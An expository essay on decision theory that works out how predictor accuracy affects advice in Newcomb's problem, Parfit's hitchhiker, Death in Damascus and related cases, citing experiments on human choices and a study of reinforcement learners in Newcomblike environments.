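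In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a woman will die in the desert unless a passing driver takes her to town. She has no cash with her but could withdraw $1,000 to pay him when they arrive. The driver cares only about money and is good at reading people, and he will take her only if he predicts that she will pay. Nothing can force her to keep a promise to pay, and once she is safe in town, she would gain nothing more by paying.

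If her life is worth $1,000,000 to her, the policy of paying has an expected value of p × $999,000, since she pays only if the driver rescues her. The policy of not paying has an expected value of (1 − p) × $1,000,000, since she survives only if the driver wrongly predicts that she will pay. The break-even accuracy is 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 0.50025. This exceeds one half by about half as much as the break-even accuracy in Newcomb's problem with the same stakes, because a one-boxer gives up the $1,000 even if the opaque box is empty, while the hitchhiker gives it up only after a rescue, which happens only about half the time near the threshold.

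| Problem | G | H | Break-even accuracy | Restrained against greedy at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, $1,000 and $1,000,000 | $999,000 | $1,001,000 | 0.5005 | $900,000 against $101,000 |
| Newcomb's problem, $1 and $3 | $2 | $4 | 0.667 | $2.70 against $1.30 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 5 | 0.714 | 2.7 against 1.4 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $4,950 | $5,050 | 0.505 | $4,450 against $500 |
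| Parfit's hitchhiker | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.50025 | $899,100 against $100,000 |

The thresholds in the last two rows apply to an agent who ranks policies. A follower of EDT who has already seen tails, or already reached town, keeps the money no matter how accurate the predictor is, because she learns nothing useful from her choice.

### Why CDT has no threshold in Newcomb's problem

A follower of CDT should two-box however accurate the predictor is, because two-boxing is dominant. Her calculation doesn't use the predictor's accuracy, which is a pair of probabilities conditional on her choice. A better track record may change what she expects to find in the opaque box, but that changes the expected value of both acts by the same amount.

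Defenders of CDT consider this a merit. The forecast is already complete when the agent chooses, so a more accurate predictor makes her choice better evidence about the box but gives her no more power over its contents. Defenders argue that if she should take the extra $1,000 when the predictor is guessing, she should also take it when the predictor is skilled, because it adds the same amount to her winnings either way. Lewis gives essentially this reason for taking the thousand.

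CDT also has a practical advantage, because someone who follows it can ignore the question of whether a predictor's record applies to her. Someone who follows EDT may need to settle that question before she can choose, and the previous section described how hard that can be.

EDT recommends two-boxing at an accuracy of 0.5004 and one-boxing at 0.5006, but this is a weak reason to call EDT unstable. At 0.5006, one-boxing's expected value under EDT is only $200 higher than two-boxing's, so an agent who slightly misjudges the accuracy loses little by EDT's own standard.

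Leslie takes CDT's indifference to accuracy as a sign that the dominance argument is wrong. He replaces the computer with an actor who tries to copy whichever button he presses and sometimes fails. A table with four outcomes can still make the selfish button look better, although everyone agrees that it is worse if the actor usually succeeds. With prizes of a million and a thousand minutes of freedom, Leslie would press the cooperative button even if the actor failed 49% of the time. But his choice causally affects the actor's, so CDT also recommends the cooperative button. The example shows that a payoff table can mislead. Extending this lesson to Newcomb's problem requires the additional claim, which CDT's defenders reject, that a reliable correlation is as good a reason for acting as a causal influence.

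### What people choose at modest accuracy

Nozick expected people to disagree over only part of the range above 0.5005. In his 1969 paper, as Neal quotes him, he presumed that "each of us" would take both boxes if the probability of a correct prediction were only 0.6, and called it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right. At 0.6, the expected value under EDT is $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing.

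Neal, who favours two-boxing in such cases, thinks Nozick was wrong about how people would behave. He names several philosophers who have been content to argue about predictors who are right only 90% of the time. He adds that one familiar argument for one-boxing, that one-boxers earn more on average, works just as well for a predictor who is right 51% of the time.

Surveys and experiments have produced very different shares of one-boxers. In 1974, 483 of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who sent in answers, or 74%, said they would take one box. In a 1979 experiment by MacCrimmon and Larson, 17 of 19 participants did. Among professional philosophers surveyed in 2020, about 31% favoured one box and 40% favoured two. These figures come from the review in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*.

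In both experiments, participants imagined a game show that offered them $1,000. A machine had already transferred $1 million to their bank account if it had forecast that they would refuse. The machine had made 2 million predictions without error. In the first experiment, 84.8% of the 99 participants included in the analysis refused the $1,000, the equivalent of one-boxing. In the second, only 33.7% of the 92 participants did.

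The machine's record was the same both times. The second version added a sentence saying that the machine had collected information about contestants before the show. It also asked participants what they would receive if the machine was wrong, whereas the first had asked only about correct forecasts. The paper suggests that these extra questions caused most of the difference in results, because they drew attention to outcomes that people otherwise overlook. That is plausible but unproven. The two experiments recruited people from different websites, and each excluded about 70% of its participants, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks.

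Shafir and Tversky's 1992 experiment, in which 65% of participants took only the uncertain box, used a much less accurate predictor. The certain box held 20 points and the other might hold 250, so r was 0.08, well below the program's claimed responsiveness of 0.75. Their paper *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) discusses "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence an outcome although they don't believe they can.

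The most extensive recent evidence comes from *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), which reports four preregistered studies with 1,305 participants in total. In the main task, one box held $1 and the other held $3 or nothing, depending on what an "AI system" had supposedly predicted. The system made no real predictions, and participants were told nothing about its accuracy. In the first study, 41% took only one box, compared with 26% in a control group that believed a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, 45% took only one box after reading about the system and 42% after chatting with it, compared with 15.3% in the control groups.

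Participants in the second study also estimated how often the system would correctly predict the choice they had just made. The average estimate was about 62%, close to Nozick's 0.6 and below the break-even accuracy of 0.667 for these prizes. EDT would therefore have advised the average participant to take both boxes, assuming they thought the system equally accurate about the other choice. Yet over 40% of participants took one box. Nozick's guess therefore looks wrong, at least for people in general, although the experiment does not show that they were following EDT. One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates, so a higher estimate does not explain why some people took one box.

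Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how strongly they connect the act they expect to take, which the system might have predicted, with the act they finally take. Someone who treats the two acts as identical will reason like a follower of EDT, and someone who treats them as independent will reason like a follower of CDT. A model that mixed both kinds of reasoning fitted people's choices best, though a purely evidential model fitted them almost as well.

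Some participants fit neither description. They said they expected the system to predict that they would play safe by taking both boxes, so they took only one. If they were right about the prediction, they got nothing, when taking both boxes would have paid something.

In the fourth study, participants played five rounds and saw the result after each. The system always predicted one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the other half, so its responsiveness was zero for everyone. One-boxing declined in the group for whom it always predicted two-boxing, but 30.6% of them still took one box in the last round. This group's estimates of the system's accuracy rose by about one percentage point per round. That is compatible with the decline in one-boxing, because as more people took both boxes, more of them saw a correct prediction, even though the predictions never depended on their choices.

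None of these experiments told different groups of people that the same predictor had different accuracies, so they can't show at what accuracy people switch. They do show that the wording of the problem can greatly affect people's choices even when the stated accuracy stays the same.

People's choices can already be predicted accurately enough to exceed many of the thresholds. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* predicted participants' choices from their mouse movements and was right 73% of the time. If the method was about equally accurate for both choices, a follower of EDT who knew only its accuracy should take one box at any of the stakes above.

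### Giving weight to both theories

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick proposed a way to make accuracy matter without giving up CDT altogether. He had noticed that people tend to abandon their favoured answer if the visible prize becomes large or small enough. He took this as a sign that nobody is completely confident in either line of reasoning, and suggested that an agent should give some weight to each. He thought the weights reflect both doubt about which theory is correct and the legitimate force that each kind of reason has to some degree.

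The agent calculates the expected value of each act under both theories, multiplies each figure by that theory's weight, and adds the results. Let w be the weight on EDT and 1 − w the weight on CDT. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT values one-boxing at (2p − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000 more than two-boxing. CDT values it at $1,000 less. The weighted difference is

w × (2p − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

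One-boxing is therefore better if responsiveness exceeds r/w, or if p exceeds (1 + r/w)/2.

| Weight on EDT | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5005 |
| 0.1 | 0.505 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 0.005 | 0.6 |
| 0.002 | 0.75 |
| 0.001 or less | never exceeded |

An agent who gives CDT 99% of the weight and EDT 1% will take one box if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. Nozick's later proposal therefore fits badly with his guess that everyone would take both boxes at 60% accuracy. That would happen only if nobody gave EDT more than 0.5% of the weight.

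This happens because the prize is so large. A mistake costs $1,000 if CDT is right and hundreds of thousands of dollars if EDT is right, so even a small weight on EDT can be enough to favor taking one box. A commenter on the forum post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* says similarly that no argument about the problem would persuade them to risk a million dollars for an extra thousand. A variant suggested in the same discussion puts only $1,500 in the opaque box. Then r is two thirds, EDT's break-even accuracy rises to 0.833, and an agent who weights the theories must give EDT more than two thirds of the weight before any level of predictive accuracy would lead her to take one box.

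The same agent may therefore one-box in Newcomb's problem and defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose she plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of herself and thinks the copy is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 2 points more than defecting, while under CDT, defecting is worth 1.5 points more. She cooperates only if the weight on EDT exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a weight just above 0.001 was enough for her to one-box.

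A defender of CDT can reply that w should be zero. If evidence about a past the agent can't change gives no reason to act, putting a million dollars at stake doesn't create one. Nozick's method also gives the most influence to the theory on which the most money is at stake, even if the agent finds that theory implausible. Anyone who considers this a fault will want another way to handle doubt about decision theory. But if it is just ordinary caution, the agent has a reason to take one box without first deciding which theory is correct.

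### Infallible prediction

Leslie reports a common view that an infallible predictor would settle the argument in favor of one-boxing. An agent who knew that the prediction was certain to be correct could be sure of $1,000,000 by one-boxing and $1,000 by two-boxing, and nobody would rationally choose the smaller sum. He adds that many people return to two-boxing if there is even the slightest chance of error. On this view, the advice changes abruptly when p reaches 1.

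Under EDT, the advantage of one-boxing shrinks steadily as the predictor becomes less accurate, with no jump when prediction stops being perfect. Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, work through a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing is worth $10 and two-boxing is worth $1. With a predictor who is right 80% of the time, the expected values are $8 and $3, so the advantage of one-boxing falls from $9 to $5. It disappears only when accuracy drops to 55%.

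CDT's advice, as Lewis applies the theory, doesn't change abruptly either. He would take the thousand even if both prisoners were certain to choose alike, because each would still be $1,000 better off than if they had left it. But this comparison is harder to understand at p = 1. If the agent one-boxes and finds the million, CDT's defender says she would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both boxes, an outcome she was certain would not happen.

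A defender of CDT can consistently hold the box's contents fixed if "infallible" means only that the predictor never makes a mistake. Such a predictor could still have made one, just as someone who never misses a train could have missed one, and it would have made its first error if the agent had chosen differently. If "infallible" instead means that the forecast would have been correct whatever the agent had chosen, then the box would have been empty had she taken both boxes. Its contents then depend on her choice in a stronger sense than correlation, and the defender has to explain why the agent may still hold them fixed.

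Leslie describes a case of this stronger kind. He imagines a symmetrical, deterministic universe in which a double mirrors everything he does. He can ensure that his double throws a stone by throwing one himself, although he doesn't cause the double's throw. He calls this relation "quasi-causation" and argues that it is as useful as causation for getting things done. He also thinks it comes in degrees, so an imperfect double gives him a weaker reason of the same kind. His case for one-boxing therefore doesn't depend on perfect prediction, although the two meanings of infallibility do matter for CDT.

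Neal leaves perfect predictors out of his analysis because he doesn't see how one could exist in the real world, or how a participant could be absolutely certain that she had met one. For an agent without that certainty, the calculation is the same as for an imperfect predictor. Suppose she is 99% confident that the predictor never errs, thinks that it otherwise tosses a coin, and gets no evidence from her choice about which is true. Her overall probability that the forecast is right is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.995, so EDT treats the predictor exactly like one known to make five mistakes in every thousand forecasts.

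## When causal decision theory's advice depends on the prediction

A follower of CDT can ignore the predictor's record in Newcomb's problem because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast was. In a problem with no dominant act, she has to estimate how likely each forecast is. Her own inclinations are evidence about the forecast, so her estimate can change while she is deciding, and CDT's advice can change with it.

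### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, gave the standard example. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper then suppose the man knows that Death follows an appointment book, and that a person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in at the stated time.

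Consider a traveller in the same position. Suppose the book is right with probability p whichever city she chooses, and nothing she does now can change the entry. Let q be her own probability that she will go to Aleppo. Her probability that Death will be waiting in Aleppo is then

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p).

A follower of CDT holds this figure fixed while she compares the two cities. It is her chance of surviving if she stays in Damascus, and one minus the figure is her chance of surviving if she goes to Aleppo. The difference in favour of Damascus works out as

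(2q − 1) × (2p − 1).

The second factor is how responsive Death's book is to her choice. If p is above one half, Damascus looks safer whenever she leans towards Aleppo, and Aleppo looks safer whenever she leans towards Damascus. Suppose the book is 90% accurate and she is 80% sure that she will go to Aleppo. Damascus then seems to offer a 74% chance of survival and Aleppo only 26%. If this persuades her to stay in Damascus and she becomes 80% sure that she will, the two figures swap.

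A less accurate book makes the swings smaller. At 60% accuracy, the same leaning gives 56% against 44%. The city she is leaning away from still looks safer as long as the book is more accurate than a coin toss.

A follower of EDT does not have this problem. Her chance of survival is 1 − p in either city, so she is indifferent between them, whichever one she is leaning toward.

### Ratifiable choices and deliberation

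A choice is ratifiable if it is still best by CDT's calculation when the agent is certain she will make it. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem. In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable if p is above one half. Chicken also has no dominant act, but both daring and swerving are ratifiable against a driver who predicts the agent well and makes the best reply.

Some defenders of CDT respond that the traveller shouldn't act on her first calculation. Levinstein and Soares, critics of CDT, illustrate this approach in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) with a version in which Death is never wrong, the traveller values her life at $1,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. She begins 90% sure that she will stay, which makes staying worth $100 and fleeing worth $899.

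She regards herself as rational, so finding that fleeing looks better should make her more confident that she will flee. But that is also evidence that Death will be in Aleppo, so she has to calculate again. If she adjusts her confidence gradually, she ends up 50.05% sure that she will stay and 49.95% sure that she will flee. The two acts then have equal expected value, so calculating again gives her no reason to change her beliefs. This state is called an equilibrium of deliberation. The model comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, and James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius have used it to defend versions of CDT.

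The same calculation works for an imperfect Death. The traveller's balanced probability of staying is 0.5 + 0.0005/(2p − 1), which is 50.1% if Death is right 75% of the time and 52.5% if he is right 51% of the time. At an accuracy of 0.5005 or lower, the dollar is worth at least as much as the information in Death's book, and staying becomes ratifiable. This threshold for CDT is the same as EDT's threshold in Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes, because in both cases the smaller sum is a thousandth of the larger one.

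The balanced state describes what the traveller should believe at the end of her deliberation, but she must still choose a city. According to Levinstein and Soares, Joyce holds that she may choose either, while Arntzenius thinks CDT gives her no further guidance. They find both answers unsatisfactory. On Joyce's view, she may pay a dollar to flee Damascus even though she is certain to die in either city. Followers of EDT and FDT stay in Damascus and keep the dollar.

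Joyce developed his account in reply to similar cases by the philosopher Andy Egan. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce argues that Egan misapplied CDT by making agents commit before they had processed all the available information about what their acts would cause. This seems a fair answer to the charge that CDT sends the traveller back and forth forever, though it doesn't improve the traveller's prospects in either city.

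Arntzenius and Wallace defend another approach, which treats the end of deliberation as a "mixed" decision, in which the agent gives each act some probability instead of picking one. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) objects that in many of these cases the proposal depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly. He tentatively prefers Joyce's version.

### A coin for sale

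In a 2014 paper, "Dicing with Death", Arif Ahmed gave the traveller another option. For a small fee, a merchant will toss a coin to determine where she goes. Death can predict whether she will accept the offer but not how the coin will land.

She survives with probability 1 − p if she picks a city herself and 1/2 if she buys the coin toss, so the toss raises her chance of survival by p − 1/2. At 90% accuracy, her chance rises from 10% to 50%. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* restates Ahmed's argument with survival worth 10 units and death worth 0. A follower of EDT would then pay up to 4 units for the toss at 90% accuracy and up to 1 unit at 60%.

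A follower of CDT won't pay any fee for the toss. Let d be her probability that Death is in Aleppo. Staying in Damascus is worth 10 × d, going to Aleppo is worth 10 × (1 − d), and the toss is worth 5 minus the fee. Whatever d is, at least one of the cities is worth 5 or more, so the toss is never the best option if the fee is above zero, however accurate Death's prediction is. Deliberation doesn't change this, because in the balanced state, where d is 1/2, each city is worth exactly 5, which is still more than the toss.

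The book's accuracy can thus change which city looks safer to a follower of CDT without changing how much she will pay to become unpredictable. Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of CDT would refuse the coin in this situation.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who defends CDT, answered Ahmed in a blog post also titled *Dicing with death*. He argues that a follower of CDT who deliberates properly will end up undecided, so something other than reasoning must break the tie. He quotes Harper's phrase that such an agent "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". Whether she needs the merchant's coin depends on whether Death can predict how the tie will break. The table gives Schwarz's average payoffs for the possible cases, assuming Death never errs about anything he can predict.

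| What Death can predict | CDT: stay undecided | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

A follower of CDT does better than a follower of EDT in the first two rows, because her choice is unpredictable without her paying to make it so. Ahmed's example belongs in the third row, where Death can foresee anything that happens in the traveller's mind but not how the coin lands.

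Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't really recommend indecision in that row. While the agent is undecided, she expects to meet Death wherever she ends up, so indecision is worth 0, and going straight to either city looks better. But if she is certain that she will buy the toss, going straight to Aleppo looks as safe as the coin and saves the fee. No choice or state of indecision is stable, which Schwarz admits is "a little awkward". He suggests that decision theory might give no advice here, or might need a further rule for comparing unstable states. Deciding to buy the toss comes out best by the measure he proposes. Most people want that answer, but CDT's usual formula doesn't give it without the extra rule.

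He also tries to weaken the intuition behind the example by increasing what the traveller must give up to have the coin tossed. Suppose she must give up her arms. If she is confident that she will make this sacrifice, she can reason that walking straight to Aleppo would give her the same even chance and leave her arms intact. But this works only if Death fails to foresee her reasoning, and in Ahmed's example Death usually foresees it.

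Lu objects that Death's powers need explaining. A being who can foresee every decision but not a coin toss is strange, and Lu argues that once someone explains how this is possible, it is no longer clear that the traveller should buy the coin. A defender of CDT may then accept the theory's advice to refuse it. This objection has some force when Death is a nearly perfect predictor, but less when the predictor is right 60% of the time. That accuracy takes no uncanny power, and the coin would still lower the traveller's risk of death by 10 percentage points.

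Levinstein and Soares give another example, Death on Olympus, in which deliberation doesn't help CDT. The traveller can go to Damascus or Aleppo, where meeting Death is worth $0 and escaping him is worth $1,000. She can also climb Mount Olympus, where meeting Death is worth $500, because she then gets to talk to the gods, and escaping him is worth −$1. Either city is better than Olympus wherever Death is, so no standard version of CDT allows the climb. Yet if Death is never wrong, climbers get $500 and everyone else gets nothing. If he is right with probability p about each destination, a city is worth $1,000 × (1 − p) under EDT and the climb is worth $501 × p − $1, so EDT recommends climbing when p is above about 0.667. Someone who is content to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem can defend refusing to climb in the same way, since the climb is dominated just as one-boxing is.

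### The adversarial offer

A seller might profit from a buyer who follows causal decision theory. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her predictions are 75% accurate.

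If he buys a box, there is a 25% chance that it contains $3, so on average he gets back $0.75 for his dollar and loses $0.25. A follower of EDT therefore buys nothing.

A follower of CDT reasons that the seller left at most one box empty, since she knew he could buy at most one. His probabilities that each box is empty therefore add up to no more than 1, so he must give at least one box an even or better chance of containing $3. He values that box at $1.50 or more, expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying it, and buys it. After paying, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

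The buyer's average result depends on how accurately the seller predicts the choices of people who buy. If the seller is right with probability p whichever box the buyer takes, the buyer's average result is $3 × (1 − p) − $1, so he loses money on average when p exceeds 2/3.

| Seller's accuracy | Average result of buying | What a follower of CDT expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | gain of $0.50 | gain of at least $0.50 |
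| 0.6 | gain of $0.20 | gain of at least $0.50 |
| 2/3 | $0 | gain of at least $0.50 |
| 0.75 | loss of $0.25 | gain of at least $0.50 |
| 0.9 | loss of $0.70 | gain of at least $0.50 |

A seller who predicts less accurately can still profit by lowering the prize. A follower of CDT will buy if the prize is above $2, so a seller with 55% accuracy could set it at $2.10. The buyer would expect to gain at least $0.05 but would lose about $0.055 on average. For any accuracy above 50%, there is a prize at which a follower of CDT would buy and lose money on average.

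In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can answer the old argument that one-boxers end up richer by saying that the predictor never gave her a chance at the million. The buyer can't give a similar answer, because he could have kept his dollar.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday. He knows he will buy one, and on Monday he evaluates that purchase as any observer would, at an average loss of $0.25. So he pays $0.20 to avoid it, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. By the formula above, he prefers paying on Monday if the seller's accuracy is above about 0.733.

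Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* describes a related case in which someone is offered $1,000 to delay choosing between two boxes by five minutes. A follower of CDT declines, and foreseeably gives up $1,000 without being better off in any other way.

### Objections to the adversarial offer

The buyer loses money only if the seller can predict him. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that most people are somewhat predictable even when this puts them at a disadvantage. They cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. A buyer that is a deterministic program can't avoid being predictable to a seller who has its source code.

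If the buyer can toss a coin that the seller can't predict, he finds $3 half the time and makes an average profit of $0.50. But ordinary CDT never recommends tossing it over simply choosing a box. At best he is indifferent between the boxes, and he may settle the tie by a predictable habit, such as taking the one whose name comes first in the alphabet. The seller can also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing it would then lose him money, so a follower of CDT would choose a box without it, as before.

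Schwarz's more basic objection, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, is that the argument applies only to a version of CDT that uses the buyer's probabilities from before he deliberated. On the version Schwarz prefers, a choice is rational only if it still has the highest expected value when the buyer makes it, so buying either box is not rational. Neither is buying nothing, because a buyer who is certain to refuse should think that both boxes are probably full. He should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than a follower of EDT, who buys nothing.

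If the seller can foresee it, there is no equilibrium, as in Ahmed's example. Schwarz says that not buying is then intuitively better than buying, but that he could understand someone who said rationality neither permits nor forbids any option. On either answer, CDT does not recommend buying, but it also doesn't give a buyer who knows he is predictable EDT's simple advice to keep his money.

The sure loss on Monday takes two decisions, which raises the separate question of how an agent should treat her own future choices. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that she should make the most of what she controls now and treat her future choices like those of another person. On this view, the loss resembles mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players would have done better by cooperating but neither could bring that about alone.

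Schwarz is responding to another of Ahmed's cases, Newcomb Insurance. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. If the predictor is right more than 75% of the time, she should bet that the forecast was right. But whichever boxes she took, switching both her choice of boxes and her bet would have paid $50 more, whatever the forecast was. Schwarz replies that she never controls both choices at once.

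He acknowledges that the comparison with two players is imperfect, because an agent with stable goals wants the same thing at both stages. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the agent in Newcomb's problem has a reason to change her view, because she loses her influence over the forecast once the predictor has made it. Nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday, and the buyer evaluates the purchase differently on Tuesday only because it is now his present choice.

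A follower of CDT could avoid the Monday payment by adopting a policy for both days and keeping to it. Buying nothing is better than paying to opt out, so he would refuse on Monday. But he would still buy a box if he faced a single offer with no Monday stage. His choices would also depend on when he started planning. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine someone who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has her brain scanned by a predictor on Friday and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the policy that would have been best on Thursday, she takes one box, because the scan had not yet happened. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision comes after the scan, so she takes both boxes.

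One modification of CDT avoids the loss even in the single offer. The buyer considers several sets of probabilities, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judges each purchase by the set that is worst for it. By that standard he expects to lose money on either box, so he keeps his dollar. The modified theory still recommends two boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both pays $1,000 more on every set of probabilities. However, unless the buyer had some reason to narrow the range of probabilities he considers, he would also turn down a seller who was merely guessing, and miss an average profit of $0.50.

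The argument also assumes that the buyer is risk-neutral. Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* considers how risk aversion and deliberation might together defend CDT. This could help a buyer whose best box looks like an even gamble, but a seller with accurate enough predictions could respond by offering terms that look better.

### Learning by trial and error

Computer programs that follow no explicit decision theory can also make unstable choices. In reinforcement learning, a program tries acts, receives numerical rewards and comes to favour the acts that have brought high rewards. A value-based learner estimates each act's expected reward and increasingly picks the act with the highest estimate. Its policy is the set of probabilities with which it picks each act.

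Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied such learners in settings where rewards depend on the policy as well as the act. Their example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. If other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, the car may learn that careful driving brings more reward. But if it then drives carefully every day and other drivers learn this, they will cut in front of it more often, and careful driving will bring less reward than it did during training.

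Their main theorem concerns learners whose policies settle down. Suppose a learner's estimates become accurate if its policy settles, and its choices come ever closer to always having the highest estimated value. Then any policy it settles on must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it still uses has the highest expected reward given that policy. If some other act paid more, the estimates would eventually show this and the learner would move away. (The estimates will be accurate for every act only if the learner keeps trying them all. A learner that stops experimenting can get stuck on one-boxing.)

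In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads the learner's policy. If the learner one-boxes with probability x, the opaque box is full with probability x, whichever act the learner then picks. One-boxing earns 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty. Two-boxing earns 5 more in either case, whatever the policy, so always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. But a policy's average reward is 5 + 5x, so a learner that settles on a policy in this environment earns 5 per round, when it could have earned 10 by always one-boxing.

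Requiring a policy to be ratifiable does no harm in this version of Death in Damascus. Death knows the traveller's probability of choosing each city but can't predict the outcome of the random draw, so choosing each city half the time is both the only ratifiable policy and the best one. Learners that always give most of their probability to the act that currently looks best can never settle on this even split. In simulations of an asymmetric version, learners that gradually reduced their randomness reliably found the right mixture if they reduced it slowly enough.

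Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but they also construct a problem in which a large class of learners almost surely never settles on a policy. Simulated learners also seemed not to settle, and kept switching between acts, in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent copies the learner's probabilities and a loss lowers the learner's reward by ten times as much as a win raises it.

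These results depend on the predictor responding to the learner's policy. If it instead forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy p, and the learner can't randomise unpredictably, the rewards depend only on the act, and this becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The average reward is then 10 × p for one-boxing and 15 − 10 × p for two-boxing. If p is above 0.75, a learner that explores enough will come to take one box, as EDT recommends, although it would have learned to take both if the predictor had read its policy perfectly.

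## Why the method of prediction matters as well as its accuracy

Bell and colleagues' learners would come to take one box against a predictor with a fixed accuracy of 80%, but both boxes against one that read their policies perfectly. They would choose differently because the two predictors responded to different things, which an accuracy figure doesn't show. The advice of some decision theories also depends on how a predictor works, even when her accuracy stays the same.

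### Three predictors with the same accuracy

Suppose three predictors each correctly forecast the choices of 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers, with the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000 at stake.

One predictor is a statistician in a town that Neal imagines, whose Norwegian and Italian families differ in what they eat, where they worship and what they read. She bases her forecasts on records such as library loans or bowling scores. Participants don't know which records she uses, or how anything in them relates to people's choices.

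Another predictor is a lookalike, who has much the same temperament and education as the participant. She imagines facing the boxes herself and predicts that the participant will choose as she would.

The last predictor runs an accurate computer simulation of the participant's reasoning, but a careless assistant then prepares one opaque box in five incorrectly.

| Predictor | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
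| Statistician | both boxes | one box | both boxes |
| Lookalike | both boxes | one box | one box only if she and the participant use the same procedure |
| Simulator | both boxes, unless the participant may be the simulation | one box | one box |

A follower of EDT expects $800,000 from one-boxing and $201,000 from two-boxing in every row, as long as she knows nothing that reveals the forecast. UDT's advice matches EDT's if its user treats her policy as evidence about the forecast. It matches FDT's if she considers only whether she and the predictor share a procedure.

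If an FDT agent's procedure had a different output, the simulation's output would also be different because it runs the same procedure, but her library record would stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares call the agent's link with the simulation "subjunctive dependence", and distinguish it from causal influence and statistical correlation.

They need this distinction because they want an agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Their version gives both problems the same stakes, with smoking worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer worth $1,000,000. They argue that the problems still differ because a follower of CDT would willingly bind herself to one-box before the predictor made the forecast, but would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, since not smoking would not improve her health.

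By this test, the statistician may be more like the lesion than like the simulator. If she predicts from the participant's birthplace, no commitment the participant made last week would have changed her forecast. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, make a similar point about a predictor who reads people's DNA at birth. At any time after her birth, a follower of CDT would see no reason to commit to one-boxing.

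### MacAskill's Scots and English

Besides a case about a visible prediction error, MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) contains two objections that concern the method of prediction. One is that FDT fails to recommend one-boxing against most realistic predictors:

1. FDT recommends one-boxing only if the prediction depends on the agent's own algorithm or something sufficiently similar.
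2. A predictor can beat chance without any such dependence. She might know that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, or how the agent has acted in the past, or that the transparent box is the agent's favourite colour.
3. Most ways of predicting people's choices are like this.
4. FDT therefore recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem.
5. The intuition in favour of one-boxing, which was supposed to motivate FDT, has nothing to do with how the predictor works.

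If all five are true, FDT usually fails to give the answer that made it attractive.

The nationality example has to be changed before FDT and EDT disagree about it. Someone who knows that she is English and that the predictor looks only at nationality can work out the prediction, as the philosophy student who faced Cassandra could. Commenters on the essay noticed that EDT then recommends taking both boxes too. The theories disagree in a case like Neal's town, where the participant can't tell what the records imply about her.

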